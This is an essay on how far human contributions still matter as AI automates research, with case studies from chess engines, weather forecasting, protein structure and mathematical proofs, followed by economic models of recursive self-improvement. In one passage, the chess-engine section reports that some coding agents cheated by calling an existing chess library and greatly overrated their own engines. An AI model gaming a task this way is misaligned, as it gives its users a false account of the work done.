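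Matovic wondered whether so few successes amounted to trial and error. Triller replied that people also work by trial and error, but with a better success rate. If 500 patches per Elo point were typical, a gain the size of Stockfish 18's would take more than 20,000 patches, but scripts can keep going for as long as someone pays for them. With permission to add whatever passed, Triller's system might have kept improving Stockfish very slowly after every contributor had left, though one successful patch is weak evidence for that. In Cotra's terms, the field would then have reached adequacy, the first point at which AI alone can make any progress, while remaining very far from parity.

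By 2026 AI agents were writing whole chess engines. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build 34 engines in 17 programming languages. They gave the agents no chess knowledge and no instructions on how to design an engine. The agents produced at least one working engine in every language, including Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with only eight commands. The best engines reached about 2100 Elo, the level of a strong club player. In a common language, a first version took a handful of prompts and cost an estimated $2 to $30.

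Dylan Hogarth got much further in about a week with Claude (*Sable 1.6*, Hogarth 2026). He estimated the rating of his engine, Sable, at about 3200 after 640 games against four engines with known ratings. Claude wrote the code and, according to Hogarth, made most of the technical choices, from how the program stores the board to how it searches. His instructions were about as general as "make it stronger". He ran the training on his own computer, decided which ideas to pursue and judged whether apparent gains were real, dropping a couple of supposed improvements after testing them. A later version, renamed Onyx, was about 190 points stronger, so its rating should be around 3390.

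Hogarth's judgement may explain some of the difference between Sable and the engines in Acher and Jézéquel's study. But it's hard to say how much, because he also spent longer on Sable and trained a neural network over four rounds of self-play. A report in the newsletter *Loop Daily* (2026) suggests that agents can close part of the gap alone. It describes an engine that reached 2718 Elo in 70 automatic experiments, with no human edits to the code after the first day.

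None of these engines is close to the top. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 on the May 2026 list from CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines against each other. That is about 400 points above Onyx, which would score about 9% against it, and 590 above Sable, which would score about 3%. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because Stockfish ran on eight processor cores and Hogarth's estimates are for one, but Stockfish has also had two major releases since. Human programmers can still build engines that compete at the top. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that Reckless, an engine by a team of three, applied to join the Top Chess Engine Championship in August 2024 and came 22nd in its first event there. In 2026 it qualified for the final against Stockfish, finishing one point behind it both in their eight games and in the qualifying table.

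The agents are improving quickly, though. In *Rexigon chess* (2025), the programmer silentshark presented Rexigon, an engine built with Claude 3.5 and rated about 2400. He thought that with a bit more work it would catch up with his own engine, Francesca, which had taken him many years. Sable was about 800 points stronger than Rexigon, and Onyx was almost 200 points stronger than Sable.

Programmers who have used agents on existing engines report that the agents still need a fair amount of supervision. In *A claude code experiment, EXchess reborn as "Leaf"*, Daniel Homan says he was "blown away" by Claude Code, which he used to modernise an engine he had stopped working on years earlier. But he had to give it specific instructions and ask for a plan to review first. One change to the training method failed until he had read up on the subject and could explain what he wanted. After 50,000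 training games, his new neural network was still at least 300 points weaker than the old hand-written evaluation. Another engine developer in the discussion said that Claude saved him time reorganising code, but introduced bugs in new features and sometimes got stuck altogether.

In *YATT*, Matovic called this the "Centaur phase of programming", after the name for human-engine teams in chess, and asked how long it would be before fully autonomous agents took over. Ed Schröder, who wrote Rebel, joked in the discussion of Sable that hand-written evaluation had died in about 2020 and, it seems, hand-written code six years later.

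### Is AI research like this?

Chess engine development was an obvious candidate for early automation. Success has a single measure that is exact and easy to apply, a failed experiment harms nobody, and a promising change takes hours or days to test. AI research has many measures of success, some of them poor, and its most important experiments are very expensive. If people remained necessary for so long in improving chess engines, one could expect them to remain necessary even longer in AI research.

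But people kept their role in improving chess engines mainly because no machine could program. Stockfish has long been able to beat any grandmaster, but it can't write code. The years between Deep Blue's victory and the first useful coding agents are therefore weak evidence of how long people can stay ahead of a machine that can compete with them at engineering. The relevant period begins with experiments like Triller's and has lasted only a year or two.

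A different objection, raised in a reply to Christiano, is that chess may not be typical of AI. People choose it because it is easy to measure, its record of steady progress is unusually long, and for most of that time the progress came from small, chess-specific tricks. Christiano answered that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks", and that looking at several fields is better than looking at none. Stockfish's history partly supports both views. Hundreds of patches were worth about a point each, but in 2020 a single idea from outside chess changed how the engine worked. An agent that writes thousands of small patches could replace much of that patch work without ever proposing an idea like the one in 2020.

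Stockfish may also be an unfairly hard test for a language model. People have been improving it for well over a decade, and most of the remaining improvements are worth a point or less. Agents could find it easier to advance a younger field with larger gains left, even if its results are harder to measure. Sable's rapid progress from nothing fits this, although its techniques were already well known.

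The most important difference is that general-purpose agents can work on their own code. The same kind of agent that wrote Sable can edit the programs that train AI models, as in the researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project. Fortune (2026) described that project as close to the old idea of an AI that keeps optimising its own code and training. The closest equivalent in chess is self-play, in which each version of a network produces the games that train the next. But self-play changes only the numbers inside the network, not the engine's design.

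An agent that can change its own code gains little if it can't tell which changes are improvements. In chess, people solved this problem by building Fishtest. The agents in Acher and Jézéquel's study had to set up their own tests, and they typically overrated their engines by 200 to 1,100 Elo points. They played too few games and played them too fast. A few cheated by calling an existing chess library instead of writing an engine. Newer models may be more careful. In the discussion of Sable, the programmer Colin Jenkins described a contest in which models take turns having to improve on the best engine so far, with optional testing tools. Grok 4.3 ignored the tools, but Claude Opus 4.8 ran a sequential probability ratio test on its engine.

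If agents can measure their own progress reliably, their improvements could also build on each other in a way that Stockfish's never did. A stronger Stockfish doesn't make Fishtest faster, because its test games take about as long as the clock allows. A better coding agent could write the next agent sooner, or write a better one, at least until it had to wait for computing power.

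## Human contributions in weather forecasting, protein structure and mathematics

Chess is a narrow game, but there are also records of what people add to a machine's work in other fields. Weather forecasters have compared their forecasts with the computer's for decades. A protein structure prediction contest ranks automatic entries separately. Several mathematicians and computer scientists who published AI-generated proofs in 2026 also described their own contributions.

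### Forecasters and their computer models

A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how the air in each part will change. Forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center look at several models and recent observations, then draw their own map of the rain they expect. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) compared the forecasters' maps and the models' forecasts with the rain that fell.

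Their main measure, the threat score, shows how well a forecast picked out the places that got at least an inch of rain (25.4 mm) in 24 hours:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

Suppose a forecast predicts heavy rain in 100 grid squares, and heavy rain falls in 100 squares, 40 of which were in the forecast. That makes 40 hits, 60 misses and 60 false alarms, so the score is 40/160, or 0.25. The main American global model, the GFS, scored 0.14 in 1993 and 0.25 in 2012.

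Over those two decades, the forecasters' maps for the next day scored 20–40% better than the GFS and another American model. With a 30% lead over the GFS in 2012, they would have had about 49 hits in the example instead of 40. Their lead over the stronger European model was only 5–15% between 2008 and 2012, but it nearly doubled during those years.

The forecasters stayed ahead of the GFS even as it improved. At its long-term rate of progress, the GFS would have needed about 13 years to reach the forecasters' 2012 score. An earlier study put the gap at 14 years in 2001. Better models also helped the forecasters. Their yearly scores correlated closely with the models' (about 0.9), though this may partly be because the weather is easier to predict in some years.

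Part of the forecasters' lead may have come from having newer observations, since they finished their overnight map five hours after the GFS results arrived and three hours after the European ones. Novak and colleagues therefore tested an automatic forecast that came out only an hour before the forecasters' own. It combined several models, corrected their usual errors, and gave less detail where the models disagreed. In 2012 the forecasters did no better than this program at predicting an inch of rain, either one or three days ahead.

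At one inch, the forecasters' lead over the GFS was about as large three days ahead as one day ahead. For extreme rain (three inches or more), they improved on single models most one day ahead, and three days ahead they had no clear advantage in 2011 or 2012. They improved temperature forecasts most when they changed a statistically corrected GFS forecast by at least 8°F (4.4°C). This fits the rule for overruling a chess engine, since a forecaster who makes such a large change probably has a good reason. But the automatic blend matched them on extreme rain too, and they did not beat the best automatic temperature forecasts.

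The program did so well because it had taken over much of what the forecasters did. Beyond 36 hours, they based their rain forecasts almost entirely on blends of models, and since 2004 they had used software to set each model's weight for temperature. Machines took over the calculations first, then the work of weighing them against each other. Forecasters might still add something by starting from the automatic blend and correcting it, which Novak and colleagues considered the key test for the future.

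The Weather Prediction Center was still scoring its own rain forecasts against the models in March 2025, more than a decade after the automatic blend had caught up. Forecasters also do work that a threat score does not measure, such as keeping successive forecasts consistent and helping people decide how to respond to them.

Since then, forecasters have had a new kind of automatic forecast to beat, made by machine-learning models. The European centre began running one such model, AIFS, as part of its regular service in February 2025. These models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, and they need far less computing power for each forecast. The 2012 results predate these models and can't show whether people improve on their forecasts. But forecasters had lost their measurable lead over the best automatic forecast before these models arrived, so AI can't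 have caused the original loss.

### Protein structure contests

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. CASP, a contest held every two years, gives research groups the sequence of a chain and asks them to predict a shape that a laboratory has determined but not yet published. CASP's *TS Analysis* ranks the groups on a score called GDT_TS:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4,

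where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 70, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 87.5.

The contest publishes one ranking for automatic servers and another for all groups, including those in which people may intervene. Comparing the two comes close to a removal test, but people don't account for all of the difference. Human groups have more time and can study the servers' predictions before they submit their own. A group may also enter the human category with a program that makes nearly all of its predictions. Google DeepMind did so in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and won by a wide margin, so the human category's lead that year was mostly due to AlphaFold's lead over other methods.

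By 2024 nearly everyone had AlphaFold. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) found that in most categories of that year's contest, the best group did only slightly better than AlphaFold alone. Most groups, especially the successful ones, had built some version of it into their methods. The best groups' small lead also reflects any other software they used, so the people themselves may have contributed even less.

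There was little left to improve in predicting the structure of single proteins. According to Yuan (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, no overall fold in the contest was beyond the entrants' methods. The remaining difficulties included irregular parts of a protein and changes of shape when it binds to something else. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* examined the newer AlphaFold 3 using automatic entries and one group's manual entries, in which people intervened on large targets. The program performed about as well as the top groups on proteins and on complexes of several chains.

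People could help more with the harder complexes. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classed more than 30% of the targets as very challenging, especially those with an antibody bound to its antigen. Each group predicted only about a quarter of these correctly. Expert help also still mattered a great deal in predicting RNA and DNA structures, where groups relied heavily on known structures as templates.

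Groups trying to improve on AlphaFold mostly changed its inputs. One important input is a sequence alignment, a list of related proteins from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across the list, they are probably close together in the folded protein, so a better list can lead to a better prediction. Some groups also modelled only part of a sequence. Running AlphaFold had become routine, but preparing difficult cases for it took skill.

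That skill can become software too. CASP's book of methods describes several entries from one laboratory, including a group called CSSB-Human and another that generated alignments through structure searches and sequence design. Once such a method works reliably without supervision, a server can use it. Weather forecasters lost their advantage to a program that blended and corrected models in much the same way.

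### Proofs with little human input

People improved on answers that machines had already given in weather and protein structure prediction. In 2026, AI systems began to supply the central ideas in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of what humans and AI each contributed.

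The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. After decades without a smaller exponent, many researchers assumed that none existed, and they used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps before counting overheads, so its practical value is negligible. But it disproves the assumption, along with a similar one about finding the shortest routes through a network.

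An Anthropic employee set an internal version of Claude to work on open problems in cryptography. Claude was supposed to check and improve some constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found an algorithm that solves that problem faster, first for typical cases and then for all of them. The session used 16 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model writes) and had no human input.

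The algorithm speeds up a calculation with two long, thin tables of numbers, one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns. Multiplying them gives a square table with N² entries, of which only about N²/√D are needed. Each entry takes about D steps, so calculating the needed ones separately takes about N²√D steps, while calculating the whole table takes about N². Claude started from a 1982 method for the whole table and left out operations that served only unneeded entries, which reduced the number of steps to about N²/D^0.063.

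Claude succeeded where two leading specialists had failed with similar approaches. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had both helped set the records for fast matrix multiplication, had tried other algebraic formulas.

Anthropic gave them the algorithm in September. They simplified it, replaced Claude's link to the 3SUM problem with links from earlier research, and worked out a version that answers requests one at a time. That version refuted parts of three more conjectures. Claude helped them with the writing and checked details. An internal Anthropic model later verified the main results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Their paper came out in October, and another, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed the same month.

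The algorithm would still have existed without the two authors, though perhaps in a form that few people could follow. They added new results, but these don't show how much progress would have been lost without them, because nobody reported asking Claude to produce the same extensions alone. Earlier researchers contributed a great deal. Claude built on formulas from the early 1980s, and people had developed links between problems to show that the problems were hard, but those links became a way of solving them.

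A month later, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), presented a solution to another old problem, reached through a similar division of labour. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices. According to their account, quoted in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's November 2026 blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

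*Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), also from that autumn, is an exception to this pattern. It studies the related problem of finding nearly optimal trees with many computers working at once. Its authors developed the ideas in discussion with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so their contribution is much harder to separate from the model's.

People had also become less necessary for checking proofs. In August 2026 a team at Anthropic had Claude translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which took eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. The proof was already known, so this is evidence about checking proofs, not finding them.

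Software can verify a proof that people don't fully understand. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, David Turturian of Physical Superintelligence used Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, did not fully understand the proof but believed it because software had translated it into the language of the proof checker Lean. A group of specialists then explained the result.

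### Whose ideas solved Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof at once and had it 88 hours after the first agents started.

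OpenAI's staff wrote none of the Navier–Stokes proof, but they made decisions throughout. They assigned different groups of agents to each official version of the problem, some to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a counterexample. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. After nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to the others, including the group that went on to find the proof.

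These are mostly decisions about where to direct effort, and they could have mattered a lot. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens, roughly 8,000 times as many as the 3SUM session. OpenAI did not report a comparison in which the agents chose their own problems and shared results without staff involvement, so we can't tell how much the guidance added.

The dispute over credit concerns the mathematical ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation and his later work with Diego Córdoba. They combined infinitely many smooth layers of flow so that the combined flow reached infinite speed. But adding up the layers produced an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem, and the remaining step was to make it smooth.

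The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had been working on that step with help from several AI models, and by August 15 they had solved it for the Euler equations. OpenAI started its own effort on September 1, the day it heard rumours that someone had solved Millennium problems. Buckmaster suspected that news of his and Alpöge's progress had influenced OpenAI's choice of method. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that he knew of almost nobody else using that approach.

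OpenAI's mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that the company had not used the two mathematicians' prompts or proofs to prompt its models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He also said that the agents had solved the Euler problem in a completely different way, although their Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A firmer denial, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize*, ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months. That period includes the August breakthrough but not all of the earlier work.

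The agents could have found the method without any leak. The official problem includes versions with an outside force, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, where Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their research. The rumour may still have helped by persuading OpenAI that the problem was worth a lot of computing power. Choosing to attempt a problem is also a contribution, even if it adds nothing to the proof.

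Neither side disputes that both proofs rely heavily on the ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Agents could still use those published ideas if every mathematician stopped work today, so this reliance doesn't show that further progress needs people. But it's unclear whether AI could come up with such ideas itself. If agents can only complete approaches that people began, progress would slow as they used up the existing ones. The separate Euler proof suggests that agents can sometimes find their own approach, though one case can't show how often.

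Scientific American reported that some experts considered the solution a loophole because it relied on an outside force, and it was unclear whether the method could work without one. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof with no outside force, again with heavy help from AI. The mathematician Terence Tao described it that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. So two people working with AI were still producing major results months after the 10,000 agents had finished.

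### Useless, or busy with something else?

| Field | How people check the result | What machines took over first | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Compare it with the weather that follows | Calculating the forecast | Judging unusual cases and advising users |
| Protein structure | Compare it with a laboratory structure | Predicting single proteins | Preparing difficult complexes |
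| Mathematics | Run a proof checker | Finding and checking some major proofs | Choosing problems, explaining and extending results |

The human contribution looks largest when the automatic alternative is weak. Forecasters beat the GFS by 20–40% but did not measurably beat the automatic blend. A company could similarly overestimate how much it needs its researchers if it tested this by replacing them with one agent. A fair test would use many agents, with software to compare and correct their work.

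The effect on people in each field depended partly on whether they had a harder problem to turn to. Rain forecasters kept the same target, and a program caught up with them. Protein researchers could turn from single chains to complexes, and mathematicians can always ask another question. This resembles Toner and colleagues' "expanding pie", in which people keep finding new work. But people may not be needed for that work. For example, someone has to explain a machine-written proof to mathematicians, but a later model might do that better than a person.

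In mathematics, AI found the central idea for 3SUM, while people worked on making the proof readable. This is surprising because Toner and colleagues rank coming up with ideas among the harder parts of AI research to automate. Buckmaster described one of his own AI-written papers as "AI slop", even though Lean had verified the result. A proof checker can clearly show an agent that an argument is correct, but no comparable program can test whether a reader will understand it. Quanta Magazine also notes that people must still check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended.

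Proofs are also unusual because an agent can finish one without doing anything in the physical world. Matt Pines, who runs Physical Superintelligence, pointed out that conclusions in physics still need experiments. AI research falls in between. Agents can run its experiments on computers, but a large training run takes much more time and money than checking a proof, and its result may not show whether the idea behind it was good.

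## What economic models say about the last human tasks

In weather forecasting, protein prediction and mathematics, machines took over some tasks and left others to people. Several economists and AI researchers have modelled what would happen if machines took over all but a few of the tasks in AI research. Their models show when the remaining human tasks would hold back everything else and when they would hardly matter, but can't predict which tasks would remain.

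### Amdahl's law

The simplest model comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1/[(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 95 of them instant. The other five hours remain, so the project is 20 times as fast, and better AI on the same tasks can't speed it up any further. If AI did its part 100 times as fast instead of instantly, the project would take 5.95 hours and be about 17 times as fast.

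People would then do only 5% of the original work, but the project could never finish without them. Their work would take up 84% of the shorter project's time, or all of it if AI were instant. Their time would also matter more, because saving an hour would shorten the five-hour project left by instant AI by 20%, compared with 1% for the original project.

A company with many projects would move its staff to the tasks that AI couldn't do. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) calculate that if AI did 95% of the tasks, the remaining 5% would get 20 times as much human effort as before. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that the company would also have a strong reason to automate those tasks. If AI took over half of the last 5%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 20 times to 40 times. Automating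 the same amount of work when humans still did all the work would have made the project less than 3% faster.

Amdahl's law assumes that AI can't do the remaining tasks at all and that every project needs the same amount of them. But a laboratory might be able to use less human work, for example by running ten experiments instead of asking an experienced researcher which one is worth running.

### How easily AI can replace people

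Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much output each combination of inputs gives. A standard one is

Y = [aH^r + (1 − a)A^r]^(1/r),

where Y is research output, H is human labour, A is AI labour and a is the weight of human labour. The exponent r sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which says how easily one input can replace the other.

In this example, a is 0.5 and there is one unit of human labour. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and the formula becomes Y = (0.5 + 0.5√A)². With 100 units of AI labour, output is 5.5², or 30.25. Without people it is 5², or 25, which is about 17% less. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output with people is 2/(1 + 1/A).

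| AI labour | Output at elasticity 2 | Loss without people | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Loss without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 30.25 | 17% | 1.98 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 2,550.25 | 2% | 2.00 | 100% |

At an elasticity of 2, the share of output that depends on people falls towards zero but never reaches it, while the amount grows from 0.75 units to about 50. At an elasticity of 0.5, people remain indispensable, and output can never exceed 2 however much AI labour there is.

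If the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour is above 1, AI can make some progress alone from the start, so the field has already reached what Cotra calls adequacy. In the example, the field reaches parity once AI labour exceeds one unit, and it meets her 25% rule for full automation at about 42 units. If the elasticity is 1 or below, AI labour alone produces nothing, and the field never reaches even adequacy.

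*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. These values come largely from estimates of how well capital and labour replace each other across the economy. In the models, they describe how well more of one kind of task, such as coding, can make up for a shortage of another, such as choosing experiments. They don't show whether AI can do both, so they don't establish that people will still be needed.

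Suppose AI could do the human tasks too, but a unit of AI labour achieved only 1% as much on them as a unit of human labour. If AI labour could move freely between tasks, then with 100 units of it, removing the people would halve output, even at an elasticity of 0.5. With 10,000 units, removing them would reduce output by only about 1%, because the AI labour would be worth 100 units of human labour on those tasks and the people supply one unit. So the last human tasks may matter much less if AI can do them badly than if it can't do them at all.

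Tadepalli doubts that quantity can replace quality in research as a whole. If it could, he argues, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds it more plausible that quantity can replace quality within a single task that AI can already do. So if a hundred poor attempts don't add up to one good one, the calculation above could fail for the tasks where people are most useful.

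### When people become a burden

In the standard formula, adding human labour always raises output. People's contribution can shrink almost to zero but never below it, so the formula can't represent supremacy, the point at which output would rise if the people left. To represent it, the formula needs an added term for the output lost by involving people.

Suppose that waiting for people lowers the laboratory's output by 5%. At an elasticity of 2 with 100 units of AI labour, output falls from 30.25 to 28.7, which is still more than the 25 that AI would produce alone. With 10,000 units, output falls from about 2,550 to 2,423, but AI alone would produce 2,500, so removing the people would raise output by about 3%. Removing them begins to raise output at about 1,480 units of AI labour. At an elasticity of 0.5, removing them would never raise output, because the laboratory produces nothing without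 people.

The share of time spent waiting for people would probably rise above 5% as AI got faster. If AI needs 19 days for a round of experiments and people need one day to review it, the review takes up 5% of the time. If AI finishes the round in one day and the review still takes one day, the review takes up half. Waiting for people would therefore slow research proportionally more while their work came to matter less.

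Coordination could also reduce what humans add, but the effect economists usually model is too weak to produce supremacy. They assume a "stepping on toes" effect, in which doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but still adds something.

### Can progress sustain itself?

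Better AI can do more of the research that produces the next AI. Other technologies have similar feedback loops. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which power the tools for designing new ones. At the same time, new ideas get harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. The paper also lists limits on computing power and data as factors that could slow progress.

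Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in the inputs from outside the loop, such as human researchers and computing power for training. In their model, this happens when

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

Each factor is the percentage by which one quantity grows when another grows by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On that scale the last factor is about 6.5, so the middle factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model scoring one point higher, which is the difference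 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic staff had estimated that AI multiplied their own output by about 4, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, which gives (ln 4)/16, or 0.087 per point. The three factors then multiply to about 0.56, well short of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their uplift, which would make the true figure even lower.

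But the gain per point seems to be rising. By October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated their uplift at about 12. If the two figures are comparable, uplift had tripled. That increase would meet the 15% threshold if the model scored at most about seven points higher. The comparison favors AI, because research also needs computing power.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't mean that people add nothing. The model keeps the number of researchers constant, so progress could accelerate every year and still collapse if they left. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, "R&D automatability", for the point at which AI alone can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost.

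A shortage of any important input could also weaken the loop. The need for human work could hold it back if AI can't do some part of the research, and so could a lack of computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers or for training the next model. Researchers disagree about the role of data. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, while Anson Ho and colleagues think most algorithmic progress reduces the need for data.

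Cunningham and colleagues also show how AI could cause a temporary spurt of progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing use to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, and AI could reduce it no further. This is Amdahl's law again, with the process AI can't improve in place of the human tasks.

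Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition with a reproduction number, which works much like the one for an infectious disease:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share that gets through) / rate at which research gets harder.

Suppose a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 3%, while the next improvement is 2% harder to find. If half of the gain survives testing and reaches the next system, the reproduction number is 0.75 and the effect dies out. If 80% does, the number is 1.2 and improvements build on each other.

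Burtsev expects that the share could be high even when people are heavily involved in this loop, if they evaluate and integrate AI's work efficiently. But human review can become a bottleneck as the work grows. His simulations are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured the main quantities. He also assumes that research within one paradigm eventually runs out of improvements, so the reproduction number falls below 1 again.

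Burtsev's model describes more precisely how waiting for people can slow progress. When research is very fast, the growth rate approaches the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the length of a development cycle. Suppose people raise the reproduction number from 1.4 to 1.5 but lengthen the cycle from 20 days to 30. Improvements then double about every 51 days instead of about every 41, so people slow progress even though they make each cycle more productive. If AI alone had a reproduction number of only 1.2, improvements would double every 76 days without people, and including them would speed up progress.

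Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, criticises standard growth models for leaving out how long each cycle of AI improvement takes. Some of these models predict infinite progress within a finite time. Ord shows that this is impossible if each cycle has a minimum length, however large the improvements are. He expects that automating research would shorten the cycles until they reached some other limit. Growth would then, he expects, continue at a faster but steady rate and eventually level off. Removing people would remove one source of delay, but training a new model would still take time.

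Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so progress can sustain itself across the industry but not inside either company. This matters for the removal test because a company that dismissed its researchers could still benefit from the ideas of researchers elsewhere.

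### Would progress continue without people?

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, start from the point where AI does all AI research without people. They ask whether progress would then speed up or fizzle out if computing hardware stayed fixed.

In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make AI efficient enough to run two researchers on the same hardware, so the first doubling takes two months. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers take three months to reach the next one and the four after them take four and a half, so progress slows down. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If the model is taken literally, an infinite number of doublings takes eight months in total.

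Progress would keep accelerating only if software doubles more than once each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. From progress in image recognition and other fields, Eth and Davidson estimate that it doubles one to four times. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers also had growing computing power for their experiments, which may explain part of the progress. Overall, they give a 30–60% chance that progress would keep accelerating. The chess estimate of 0.83 is below the threshold of one.

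Even if progress slowed over time, it could be fast at first. If software doubled in the first month and then doubled 0.7 times for each doubling of total research, it would become about 30 times better in the first year.

Knowing whether progress sped up or slowed down without people would not settle whether they could still add to it. Progress might be faster with people even if it sped up without them, and bringing them back might not help if it slowed because good ideas were running out. Eth and Davidson's result assumes that AI can do every task, so it can't show that AI will be able to.

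Tadepalli drops that assumption. In his model, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks but never all of them, and people concentrate on the rest. With unlimited AI labour, research could grow to at most

(1/h)^(1/(1 − e))

times what the people could do alone, where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and e is the elasticity between tasks. If h is 5%, the limit is 20 times at an elasticity of zero, as in Amdahl's law. It is 400 times at 0.5 and about 2,200 times at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, because plenty of other work can partly make up for a shortage of human work.

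Progress can keep accelerating even though it would stop at once without people. This requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. AI also has to get more work out of the same computing power, because otherwise a fixed amount of AI labour would spread over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli used recent data to estimate how fast AI efficiency improves and how fast human tasks disappear, then ran 200,000 simulations with different assumptions. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. In 37%, it didn't keep accelerating only because AI efficiency improved too slowly, and in 7%, only because the human tasks disappeared too slowly. He stresses that these percentages are not probabilities, but they suggest that the last human tasks may be a smaller obstacle to acceleration than the cost of running AI.

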